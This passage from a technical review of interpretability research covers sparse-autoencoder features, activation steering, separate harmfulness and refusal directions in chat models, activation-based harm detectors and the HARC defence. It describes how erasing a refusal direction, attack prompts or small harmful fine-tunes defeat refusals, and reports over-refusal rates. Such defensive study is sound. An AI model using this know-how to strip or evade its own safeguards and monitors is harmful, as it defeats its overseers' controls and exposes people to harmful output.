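As in the table, the SAEs in the experiment had high disentanglement and low completeness, so most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. To count the features per concept, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. For most SAE types, performance levelled off at about ten features, even for concepts as simple as past tense. For ReLU SAEs, performance was still rising at 50 features.

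These scores can mislead. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) tested them on artificial features built to have a known relation to the concepts. It proved that the MCC of a mixed representation approaches 1 as the concepts become more correlated. In the example above, if topic and use have correlation ρ, then t + u has correlation √((1 + ρ)/2) with t, so the mixed feature scores 0.97 at ρ = 0.9. The MCC also rises by chance when there are many features and few examples. In one test with half as many features as examples, pure noise scored 0.83.

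Mueller's team avoided both problems by choosing each feature on the training sentences and scoring it on the uncorrelated test sentences. Their disentanglement scores are less reliable. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, the disentanglement score of a mixed representation rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of features grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of concepts. An SAE has far more than 40 features for four concepts, which may inflate its score. But the number of features can't fully explain the SAE's higher score, because the models' raw activations scored lower despite also having many more units than concepts.

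### Concepts that always occur together

Probes detected the concepts best, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation reached 0.9. Their scores were steady up to a correlation of 0.5, declined after that, and dropped sharply from 0.9 onward. The science probe had probably learned to treat praise as evidence of science. SpADE's scores were also steady up to 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders were at or near the top among the methods that don't use labels, and their scores stayed level up to a correlation of 1. A second experiment, which correlated past tense with passive voice, gave broadly similar results.

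The result at a correlation of 1 is puzzling because, as Mueller and colleagues note, separating fully correlated concepts would require extra assumptions. The likely explanation is that the concepts did not always occur together. Under the sampling rule the paper describes, raising the share of science sentences that are positive leaves sentiment evenly divided in the other domains. Even if every science sentence is positive, the data still contain positive, neutral and negative sentences about news. With four equally common domains, the ordinary correlation between "science" and "positive" would then be 1/√3, or about 0.58. This explanation remains uncertain because the paper also mentions selecting examples to match the desired correlation as closely as possible.

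Such data still contain the pairs that sparse shift autoencoders need, some differing only in sentiment and others only in domain. They lack only science sentences that aren't positive, and if the representation is linear, the activations for those sentences can be derived from the others by vector addition. On this reading, the stable scores show that the method still works when one combination is missing, which is a weaker result than separating concepts that always occur together.

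The same reasoning applies to acceptable use. If every virology request in a data set is hazardous, researchers can still recover the acceptable-use axis from other topics, provided those topics include both benign and hazardous requests and the axis has the same direction in virology as elsewhere. The second condition is hard to check without benign virology requests.

Another weakness of the comparison between methods is that the team trained sparse shift autoencoders on the last layer but trained the other SAEs on a middle layer, where those seemed to do better.

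### Steering one feature at a time

For the steering test, the team took the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "science" or "past", and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the last layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).) The selectivity of a feature is

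|change in the target| / Σ |changes in the values of other concepts|.

Other values of the same concept don't count, since a sentence that becomes more scientific has to become less like news or fantasy. A companion score, independence, divides the same numerator by the total change in the target caused by steering the features for other concepts. A concept with high independence responds mainly to its own feature.

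The table gives the average selectivity for three SAE types at two levels of correlation in the training data.

| SAE type | Correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

For a feature with a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the effect on the target (1/0.29). That total covers seven to nine other values, so the average side effect is less than half as large as the intended one. The total also counts a shift from active to passive twice, once for each value. It would grow if the test included more concepts, so selectivity scores from tests with different sets of concepts are not comparable.

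Average independence was also low, between 0.23 and 0.76. Some individual features had much higher selectivity than average, up to 1.29. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased average selectivity in four of the six comparisons, so skewed training examples don't seem to be the main cause of the side effects.

The disentanglement scores did not predict this. They measure which concepts make a feature active, whereas the effect of steering depends on the direction the feature adds to the activation and on how later layers process it. A feature that responds to only one concept may therefore still affect others when it is used for steering. For example, a feature that is active only on hazardous requests might work well in a monitor, but amplifying it could also change the topic or tone of the answer.

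### Effects that add without being separate

The team also steered pairs of features together and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two agreed almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that the prediction explains) between 0.98 and 1.00. An R² near 1 means only that neither feature alters the other's effect. Each feature can still move both concepts, so this result is consistent with the low selectivity. For example, suppose feature A raises the science reading by 2 and the positivity reading by 1, and feature B raises them by 1 and 3. If the effects add, steering both raises the readings by 3 and 4, exactly as the sum predicts.

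Additive side effects would be easier to correct. In the example, adding A and subtracting a third of B raises science by 1⅔ and leaves positivity unchanged. With enough features whose effects differ, one could in principle combine them into a direction that changes only one concept, even if each feature changes several. Mueller and colleagues did not test such combinations.

Some of the additivity may come from the experimental set-up. The residual stream carries the added vector directly to the last layer, where the evaluation probe takes a weighted sum of the activation. The team trained the sparse shift autoencoders on the last layer, so if they also steered there, the additivity for this method would follow from arithmetic alone.

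The probe, the weakest part of the steering test, has another problem. Five times a feature's highest activation is far outside anything the probe saw in training, so its reading can change without a matching change in the text. A few printed examples suggest that the text does change. After training on fully correlated data, for instance, amplifying a positive-sentiment feature made Pythia-70M write about a high-fidelity material in an air-conditioning system, adding a technical subject to the praise. The study is also small, with text generated from a grammar, four concepts that take only a few fixed values, and two small models. It shows that clean reading and poor control can occur together, but not how often they do in ordinary text.

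### Choosing features by their effect on the output

If features that detect a concept fail to control the model's output, perhaps the team steered the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which track the tokens in the text, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. To find output features, they amplify each feature on a neutral prompt and measure whether the tokens it should promote become more probable. One feature in Gemma-2 responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it either did nothing or made the model repeat "school". Another had an input score of zero, yet amplifying it produced coherent sentences about hair. Few features had both high input and high output scores.

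Arad and colleagues tested this on *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering towards 500 concepts. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The original results for Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 were 0.19 for SAE features, 0.32 for the difference in means, 0.60 for LoRA (fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights) and 1.08 for asking for the concept in the prompt. With their strictest filter for output features, Arad and colleagues raised the SAE score to 0.55.

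Part of this gain did not come from the filter, since their own run without it already scored 0.29. At layer 31, the original score was 0.14, their unfiltered run scored 0.39 and their filtered run scored 0.47, so most of the improvement occurred without filtering. The filter also removes concepts whose features score badly, so the filtered average covers an easier set of concepts.

Careful labelling may help as much. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features to the topic tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. For several sites, the best-matching features steered about as well as LoRA, and dropping the output test made only a modest difference. This is some evidence that features that detect a topic well can often steer the model towards it too. But the method kept at most 50 matches per site and favoured common tags, so it provides little evidence about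 rare or subtle distinctions.

A more general way to predict control uses gradients, which measure how much the model's output changes per small change in each entry of an activation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why activations alone are not enough. Suppose two units always have the same value on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first unit predicts the output perfectly, but steering it has no effect. Collecting activations on more text would not reveal this, because the two units would still never differ.

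In four models, the typical effect of steering was 3 to 5% of what a probe's weight implied. When the researchers switched off single features, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97% of cases with any effect, compared with 17 to 35% for the probes. The probes did worse than chance partly because they read only the last token, so they predicted no change for many features that were active earlier in the text, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. At five times a feature's highest activation, however, the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features. The output in these tests was the model's probability for the correct answer, so the additivity in the probe readings may not extend to what a model writes.

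Choosing features by their effect on the output makes steering stronger, but doesn't necessarily reduce side effects. When Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with features chosen by gradients, the effects on the targets were much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. Choosing features by their gradient towards "science" favors any feature that raises the science reading, regardless of its other effects.

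### Side effects across many behaviours

*AxBench* checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, added tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and refusal, and compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. Stronger steering generally caused larger side effects. Every activation method that made the model express the target concept more strongly than a good prompt did also had larger side effects overall. Very weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, but steering in the opposite direction removed the improvement or turned it into a decline. General damage to the model would not depend on direction, so the concepts seem to be entangled.

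Side effects also varied with the language of the prompt. With the difference in means on Gemma-2-2B, the target concept gained about 0.31 points both in English and in four other languages, but the loss in relevance to the instruction was 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages. A selectivity test in one language can therefore miss much larger side effects in others.

The closest large-scale counterpart to Mueller's steering test is *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, which steered with differences in means instead of SAE features. Steering one of its 67 behaviours significantly changed, on average, 33 to 50% of the others, or about 22 to 33 behaviours. Steering along random directions had almost no side effects. The similarity of two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which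 answers became more elaborate or more terse, so many of the side effects may have a common source. A language model scored the behaviours, and its reliability is uncertain because blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for only four of the 15 behaviours that people rated.

Two vectors for the same target can also have different side effects. *SteeringSafety* used two methods to steer Llama-3.1-8B away from one kind of hallucination. The vector from principal component analysis also reduced a second kind, while the vector from average differences between paired examples made it worse. One vector's failure on a selectivity test is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are inseparable, because another vector for the same concept may pass.

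## Harmfulness and refusal as two directions

In 2024, researchers found a single direction in each of several chat models that mediates refusal. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They computed the direction as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, and others later used it to measure harmfulness too. But a chat model refuses most harmful instructions and answers most harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal vary together in such a sample, as topic and use did in the earlier example with virus questions. The difference in means therefore can't show which of the two the direction follows.

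### Harmful requests that the model answers

Harmful instructions that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses can separate harmfulness from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected such instructions and checked whether their activations lay closer to those of refused harmful instructions or to those of answered harmless ones. A harmful instruction that the model answers should lie near the refused harmful ones if activations cluster by harmfulness, and near the answered harmless ones if they cluster by behaviour.

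A chat template adds a few fixed markers between the user's instruction and the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues had already noticed that models refuse harmful instructions much less often without these markers. The exceptions clustered by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, but by behaviour at the last marker. The team also checked neighbouring positions, but both kinds of exception were placed correctly by harmfulness in every model only at the last token of the instruction.

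When the model wrongly refuses a harmless request, its activations therefore resemble those for other harmless requests at the end of the instruction, but those for refused requests by the time the answer begins. The model refuses even though the information it needed to accept the request was available. With attack prompts, which people write to get around refusals, the activations at the last marker often resembled those for accepted requests, although for some kinds of attack they still resembled those for harmful requests at the end of the instruction.

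Refusals of harmless requests may have more than one cause. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing a refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, so the direction affected behaviour. But the harmless requests that the model refused had projections onto this direction similar to those of requests it answered, so the direction alone doesn't explain why the model refused them.

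The clustering results also have another possible explanation, which the team acknowledges in its summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Both positions might encode harmfulness, with the model's assessment changing between them. If so, the model would end up representing a wrongly refused request as harmful. Ruling this out requires an intervention.

### Reversing what "No" means

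Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction at the last marker after it. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Steering harmless instructions along either direction made the models refuse, so an ordinary steering test can't distinguish the two.

The reply-inversion test can. After each instruction, the team asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for an agreeable word and a harmless one for a negative word. Their examples came out as follows:

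| Request | Unsteered answer | Steered along harmfulness | Steered along refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The harmfulness direction leads to a refusal in the ordinary test and to "Certainly" in this one, so it changes the answer as a change in apparent danger would, rather than simply promoting negative words. The refusal direction changed the answer in the bomb example from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that made the request look more dangerous would have left "Certainly" in place. The cake example shows little about the refusal direction, because the answer was already "No".

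However, a reader commenting on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" is not refusing, because the model has still answered the question. The team confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No" answers. They suggested that the direction may work superficially, by eliciting words that usually signal refusal. "Refusal direction" therefore describes an effect on the output, and it remains unclear whether the model represents a decision to decline.

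*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports several independent directions, and whole cones of directions, that mediate refusal, so there are more than two directions in total. It also confirms that directions at right angles can still interfere with each other, which makes the low cosine similarity in Llama 2 weaker evidence of separateness than the reply-inversion test. *ALTSTEER* (2026) holds harmfulness fixed to get a cleaner refusal direction. It subtracts the average activation for harmful prompts that the model answers from the average for harmful prompts that it refuses.

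### A detector that doesn't rely on refusal

If harmfulness has its own direction, that direction should survive changes to refusal. Zhao and colleagues examined models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions and found that the harmfulness signal had barely changed. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports a similar result for 12 small models from four families. Some were public versions with the refusal direction removed from the weights. In these versions, a harmfulness direction separated harmful from benign requests about as well as in the ordinary chat models, with AUROC differing by at most 0.003. It also worked in base models, which had not yet been trained to chat or refuse.

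Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls in. It was 75% accurate on one class of attack prompts for Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. But Latent Guard did worse than Llama Guard 3 on plainly worded requests, where Llorente-Saguer measured AUROCs of 0.959 and 0.994 respectively. The gap is much wider at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of benign requests, where Latent Guard caught 57.6% of harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%. A detector that reads activations may therefore be useful alongside a dedicated classifier, but these results don't support using it as a replacement.

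### From the prompt into the answer

The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies by layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between them peaked around layer 12 of 32 and then fell, and the directions were furthest apart in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rose sharply at the end. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found only weak alignment between harmfulness and refusal-related directions.

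*SafeDepth* (2026) trained a probe at every layer and found that probes could detect harmful intent before the model's behaviour was settled. Changing which later layers the model ran could still turn a refusal into a harmful answer, although this happened in only six combinations of prompt and layer.

Chua and colleagues then looked at activations while the model was answering, averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Let B be the average for benign answers, H for harmful answers and R for refusals. They obtained the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction. Their two new directions, before scaling to length 1, are

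harmfulness while answering = H − B,

refusal while answering = R − H.

Successful attacks suppressed at least one of the two directions at the end of the prompt. The harmfulness signal usually appeared in the activations once the model began to answer, even when it had been absent from the prompt, but the model kept writing the harmful answer.

The average for harmful answers, H, is added in one answer direction and subtracted in the other, so the cosine between them would be −½ if the three averages were equally far apart. At layer 27, the cosine was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. In Qwen, the path from benign answers to harmful ones and then to refusals therefore bends by only about 46 degrees. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that this is closer to a single axis than to two.

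The paper repeats the analysis on Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 models, for five families in all. In every family, the direction for a concept in the prompt had a positive cosine with the direction for the same concept in the answer. The paper also reports that harmfulness and refusal separate during the answer in all five, though Qwen's cosine of 0.69 fits poorly with that. Separation at the end of the prompt varied more and was clearest in Llama and Gemma.

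### Training the two directions to respond together

If attacks succeed when one signal is present without the other, a natural defence is to make both respond to the same inputs. HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, does this with LoRA fine-tuning. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at the last marker and the refusal direction. The loss is

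max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref) for a harmful prompt,

max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref) for a harmless prompt,

where the margin m is 0.5. A harmful prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. A harmless prompt has no loss as long as neither cosine is positive. The same terms apply to the answer directions.

The objective has two more terms. One trains the model to produce refusal text for harmful prompts. The other, with ten times the weight, is a KL term that keeps predictions on benign prompts close to those of the original model. Since the directions shift as the weights change, the procedure remeasures them every 200 steps and blends the new estimates with the old. The loss rewards high values of both harmfulness and refusal on harmful examples, but it doesn't make refusal depend on harmfulness. The hope is that the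 association carries over to attack prompts outside the training set.

The table compares HARC with the original models and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same training prompts. Attack success is an average over four types of attack. Over-refusal is the share of acceptable requests from two collections that the model refuses. One of these collections, XSTest, consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python process (a running program).

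| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 0.430 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.239 | 0.275 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 0.092 | 0.035 | 0.081 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 0.632 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.257 | 0.339 | 0.409 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 0.133 | 0.026 | 0.042 |

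HARC made attacks far less successful and in most cases reduced over-refusal, while average scores on general tasks hardly changed. But the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of coupling, because ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the KL term, which by itself would discourage new refusals of benign requests.

The method depends on a harmfulness signal that the model already has. One type of attack, which left both directions nearly inactive, still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen after training. Someone with access to the weights can also undo the coupling by fine-tuning on only about 160 harmful examples.

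### Subject matter, wording and harm

These results don't establish that the harmfulness direction tracks harm. The harmful examples in these studies often come from AdvBench, a collection of instructions about topics such as weapons and crime, and the harmless ones come from general instructions, so the two sets differ in subject as well as in acceptability. They can also differ in punctuation. Llorente-Saguer noticed that AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop, while prompts from Alpaca, a common source of harmless instructions, rarely do. A classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Unless researchers remove it, the full stop is at the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues measure harmfulness.

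With the punctuation removed, Llorente-Saguer's directions still had an average AUROC of 0.982, so full stops did not fully explain the separation. When he summarized each prompt by taking each coordinate's maximum over all tokens, he got a direction about 73 degrees from the one he got by reading only the last token of the same prompts at the same layer. Both separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly. The last-token direction is the standard refusal direction, so this result is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' view that harmfulness and refusal have different directions. It also means that the harmfulness direction a researcher finds depends partly on the method.

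A small study posted on an online forum argues that the refusal direction tracks grammatical form rather than harmfulness. It used 20 sets of four texts, one for each combination of harmful or neutral content with a command or a statement. One set had commands to write a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a candle, along with a statement about each. Across nine models, grammatical form affected the texts' projections onto the refusal direction much more than content did. In 77% of the sets, the neutral text scored higher than the harmful one.

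This is weak evidence about the direction that mediates refusal. The study built its own direction from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", and reported no test of whether removing it stops refusals. Statements also contain no request, so even a genuine refusal direction might respond differently to them. The study also derived a second direction by applying principal component analysis to the differences between matched commands, and grammar still dominated. But that analysis normally subtracts the average difference first, which removes the shift from harmless to harmful that all the pairs share. The study still gives a good reason to match requests in form as well as subject.

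### Pairs that differ only in what the user wants

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) assembled 450 pairs of requests with the same topic and similar phrasing, where one asks for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. For example, one request might ask for help adapting a malicious program for unauthorized use, and the other for help analysing it during an authorized investigation. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed each pair by hand.

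For each of five models, one study computed the difference between mean activations on harmful AdvBench prompts and harmless Alpaca prompts, with final punctuation removed. This direction separated new harmful and harmless requests from broad collections with an AUROC between 0.996 and 0.999. Applied without further fitting to the main set of 70 pairs, each containing a harmful request and a harmless partner, it had an AUROC between 0.701 and 0.860. A threshold chosen beforehand to catch about 95% of harmful requests caught nearly all of those in the pairs, but it also blocked 69 to 99% of their harmless partners, including 69 of 70 for the Llama model.

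The direction did contain some information about use, because the harmful member of a pair scored higher than its partner in roughly 83 to 93% of cases. But scores also varied by topic. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about explosives score 5 and 4, and those about fraud score 3 and 2. The harmful request scores higher in each pair, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also blocks the harmless one about explosives. Even when new thresholds were chosen using labelled pairs, the average error was 23 to 33%.

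HARC's low over-refusal on XSTest is evidence that it handles alarming words well, but little evidence about how it handles dual-use knowledge. A model can handle "kill a Python process" correctly because programming is a harmless topic, even if it can't tell acceptable from unacceptable requests about malicious software. Wang and colleagues' probes failed even the easier test of alarming words, wrongly flagging 40 to 80% of XSTest's harmless requests.

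Schwarz's result doesn't transfer directly to the direction of Zhao and colleagues. He took maxima over all tokens, while they read a single token, and the 73-degree angle Llorente-Saguer found shows how much such a choice can matter. Running Latent Guard on the matched pairs would settle whether the result holds for their direction. Other evidence also suggests that harmfulness is not one general axis. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* found that, in the language model Olmo 3 7B, the directions for different kinds of harm occupied a shared space but did not converge on a single line.

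Harmfulness is harder to detect when it depends on context. *NeuroFilter* (2026) trained a general harmfulness probe on 2,000 attack prompts and 2,000 benign ones, then applied it to questions in an insurance setting, some of which were improper requests for private information. The probe's scores did not distinguish the improper requests from the other questions. Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on who is asking and why, which may not be clear from the request.

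In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used 42 pairs of matched requests to test what refusal depends on in OLMo-3. He swapped part of the activation between the two requests in each pair and measured how much of the difference in refusal moved with it. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal nearly as much as swapping a wider subspace of moral content, while the effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing as the subspace widened. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral subspace. A model could therefore represent the difference between acceptable and unacceptable use without that difference affecting its refusals. This may not hold for every model, since refusal in Llama did appear to depend on broader moral content.

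On Schwarz's pairs, the broad harmfulness direction largely separates hazardous from benign requests within each topic, but it also scores benign requests higher on some topics than on others, so it mixes unacceptable use with sensitive subject matter.

Training on labels from the matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models where Schwarz tried it, so the activations contain information that the broad direction misses. That information could still come from telltale words in the harmless requests, such as "authorized". *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) provides 115 sets of prompts that could be used for a stricter test. Within each set, the task, detail and complexity stay constant while the framing of intent varies from benign to ambiguous to malicious. To pass, an axis fitted to Schwarz's pairs should order the prompts within each set correctly and separate benign from malicious prompts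 across all sets with one threshold.

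## How further training changes the axes a model already has

Most of the experiments so far looked for axes in a finished model. But developers often keep training their models on new tasks, refusals or text from a new field, and this can change an axis that a probe or steering vector depends on. A change in behaviour doesn't reveal what happened inside the model, because very different internal changes can have the same effect on its output.

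### Four ways to change an axis

Suppose that at some layer a model represents topic along (1, 0) and hazardous use along (0, 1). Within each topic, benign requests average 0 on the second coordinate and hazardous ones average 0.4, so the gap between them is (0, 0.4). Later layers trigger a refusal when the second coordinate exceeds 0.5, so the model answers nearly everything. Further training could do four things:

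- **Move the decision boundary.** The threshold drops to 0.2, and the model starts refusing hazardous requests although their activations at this layer haven't changed.
- **Strengthen the direction.** The gap grows to (0, 0.8), and hazardous requests cross the old threshold.
- **Rotate the direction or merge it with another.** The gap might turn to (0.24, 0.32), which is as long as before but points partly along the topic direction. If it turned all the way to (0.4, 0), use and topic would share one axis.
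- **Create a new direction.** Here the starting point is different: at first no probe can separate the two groups at this layer, and training opens a gap between them.

To tell these apart, one can run the same matched requests through the model before and after training and compare the gaps.

| Change | Length of the gap | Angle between old and new gap | Probe trained on the old activations |
|---|---|---|---|
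| Moved boundary | Same | None | Works |
| Strengthened direction | Longer | Small | Works |
| Rotated or merged direction | Any | Large | Works |
| New direction | Grows from near zero | Undefined | Fails |

The table describes a single layer, but a lower threshold after layer 15 may show up as a stronger refusal direction at layer 25, so the comparison has to cover several layers. Angles between models can also mislead, because training may rotate a whole layer's coordinates while the later weights compensate. Such a rotation would not change the angle between use and topic within each model, so checking that angle would reveal it. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better probe or more examples might have found the distinction.

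In practice, training often combines these changes. HARC, for example, strengthens the harmfulness and refusal signals on the same prompts, but both directions shift during training, so it has to keep remeasuring them.

### Axes that exist before they show

A model can have an axis for some time before its behaviour reflects it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with small image generators in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They described each picture by its position in a concept space, whose axes are the factors that generated the data, such as colour and size. They trained the models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. Throughout training, they asked the models for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. Classifiers scored the colour and size of the results, so each run traced a path through concept space.

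The speed of learning depended on what the team called the concept signal,

σᵢ = |∂G/∂zᵢ|,

where G is the process that turns the concept values z into an image. The signal measures how much the image changes when one concept changes. More contrast between red and blue, for example, raised the signal for colour, and the models then learned colour in fewer steps. Early in training, a request for a small blue circle produced something closer to a familiar image: a small red circle if size had the stronger signal, or a large blue one if colour did. Later the path turned suddenly towards the correct combination.

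The team then tested whether the models could already produce the right image at that turn. In one setting, ordinary prompts succeeded after about 8,000 training steps in some runs and failed in others. Adding the direction for "blue" inside the model worked consistently from about 6,000 steps, as did exaggerating the colour in the prompt. Neither method worked much earlier, so the interventions did not create the ability by themselves. Replacing an unfinished model's prompt-processing module with one from a finished model also worked from about the same point. The remaining training therefore seems mostly to have connected prompts to axes that already existed. In tests with celebrity photographs, prompts for women with hats still failed after 2 million steps, but interventions produced such pictures.

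Park and colleagues also deliberately entangled two concepts by hiding the word "red" in some of the prompts for red triangles. As they hid it more often, the model drew purple and then red triangles when asked for blue ones. When they hid it half the time, exaggerated prompts produced the right colour after about 1,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. So a model that has a separate axis may still respond to entangled prompts as if it didn't.

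These were simple concepts, mostly in artificial images, and the models learned them from scratch rather than in further training. Such axes are also hard to use as an early warning in general. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour is retrospective, because researchers study the finished mechanism and then look for it in earlier versions of the model. Someone who wanted to catch an axis for acceptable use as it formed would have to know in advance what to look for.

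### Character traits in early pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 saved versions of the language model OLMo-3 7B. Each version continued stories about a character described as having either the trait or its opposite. The team kept coherent continuations that matched the description and took the difference in means between the two groups as the persona vector, a direction for the trait.

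Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, since the method requires a model that can write coherent text. Vectors from these early versions of the model could still steer the finished chat model. Some traits developed later than others, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists through all later training, but they also measured a large rotation. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of about 73 degrees. A cosine of 0.3 is far above chance in a space with so many dimensions, but most of an early vector is still orthogonal to the final direction. Adding an early vector of length 1 moves the activation about 0.3 along the final direction, and this shared component may account for all of the early vector's steering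 effect on the finished model.

Post-training mostly changed how strongly the traits could be expressed. Steering towards evil or sycophancy became less effective only at the stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the earliest saved version, from 1.4% of the way through pretraining, already had usable vectors. But evil vectors from versions saved before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version, so early directions don't always keep working after further training.

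### Learning a new feature without losing the old ones

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so it isn't obvious that it can create an axis instead of reusing old ones. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that it can in a simple case. Each input x is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the correct output is

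y = σ(w₁* · x) + … + σ(wₘ* · x) + σ(wₘ₊₁* · x).

Here σ is the ReLU and each w* is the direction of one feature. The network has the same form, with an adjustable output weight a for each unit:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁ · x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ · x) + aₘ₊₁σ(wₘ₊₁ · x).

The model learned the first m features exactly during pretraining. The last unit is left over, and its weight vector is very short and points in a random direction.

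"Two-timescale" means that the output weights adjust much faster than the hidden ones. In the limit where the output weights adjust instantly, each hidden vector keeps its length and turns at a rate proportional to 1/length². For the same gradient, a leftover unit of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as a unit of length 1, so it can align with the missing feature before the old features have moved noticeably.

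The theorem covers the limit where the leftover unit's length goes to zero. It assumes that all the features are perpendicular and of length 1, that m is not too small, and that

d ≥ Cm² ln(1/δ) and n ≥ C(d + ln(1/δ)),

where n is the number of fine-tuning examples, C is a constant and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

cos(wₘ₊₁(t), wₘ₊₁*) ≥ 1 − exp(−c(t − Cm)) for every time t ≥ Cm,

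where c is another constant. After an initial delay, the leftover unit converges on the new feature exponentially fast, while the old features stay where they were. The number of examples has to grow in proportion to d but does not depend on m. Learning all m + 1 features from scratch would take at least on the order of md examples.

The requirement that d exceed m² comes from the random start. A random vector of length 1 has a component of length about √(m/d) in the space spanned by the m old features. The proof holds only if this component is at most about 1/√m, which gives d ≥ m². With more overlap, the unit may converge to a wrong solution.

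Boursier and Flammarion also ran an experiment with 20 old features, 500 dimensions and 4,000 examples, without requiring the features to be exactly perpendicular. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains all weights at the same speed, fitted the training data almost perfectly but did worse on new data because it distorted the old features. To measure the distortion, they refitted only the output weights on the original task and recorded the remaining error. This test distinguishes damaged features from intact ones whose output weights have changed, so it can also help tell a rotated direction from a moved boundary. The two-speed method caused almost no distortion, and a penalty on moving the hidden weights also kept it low.

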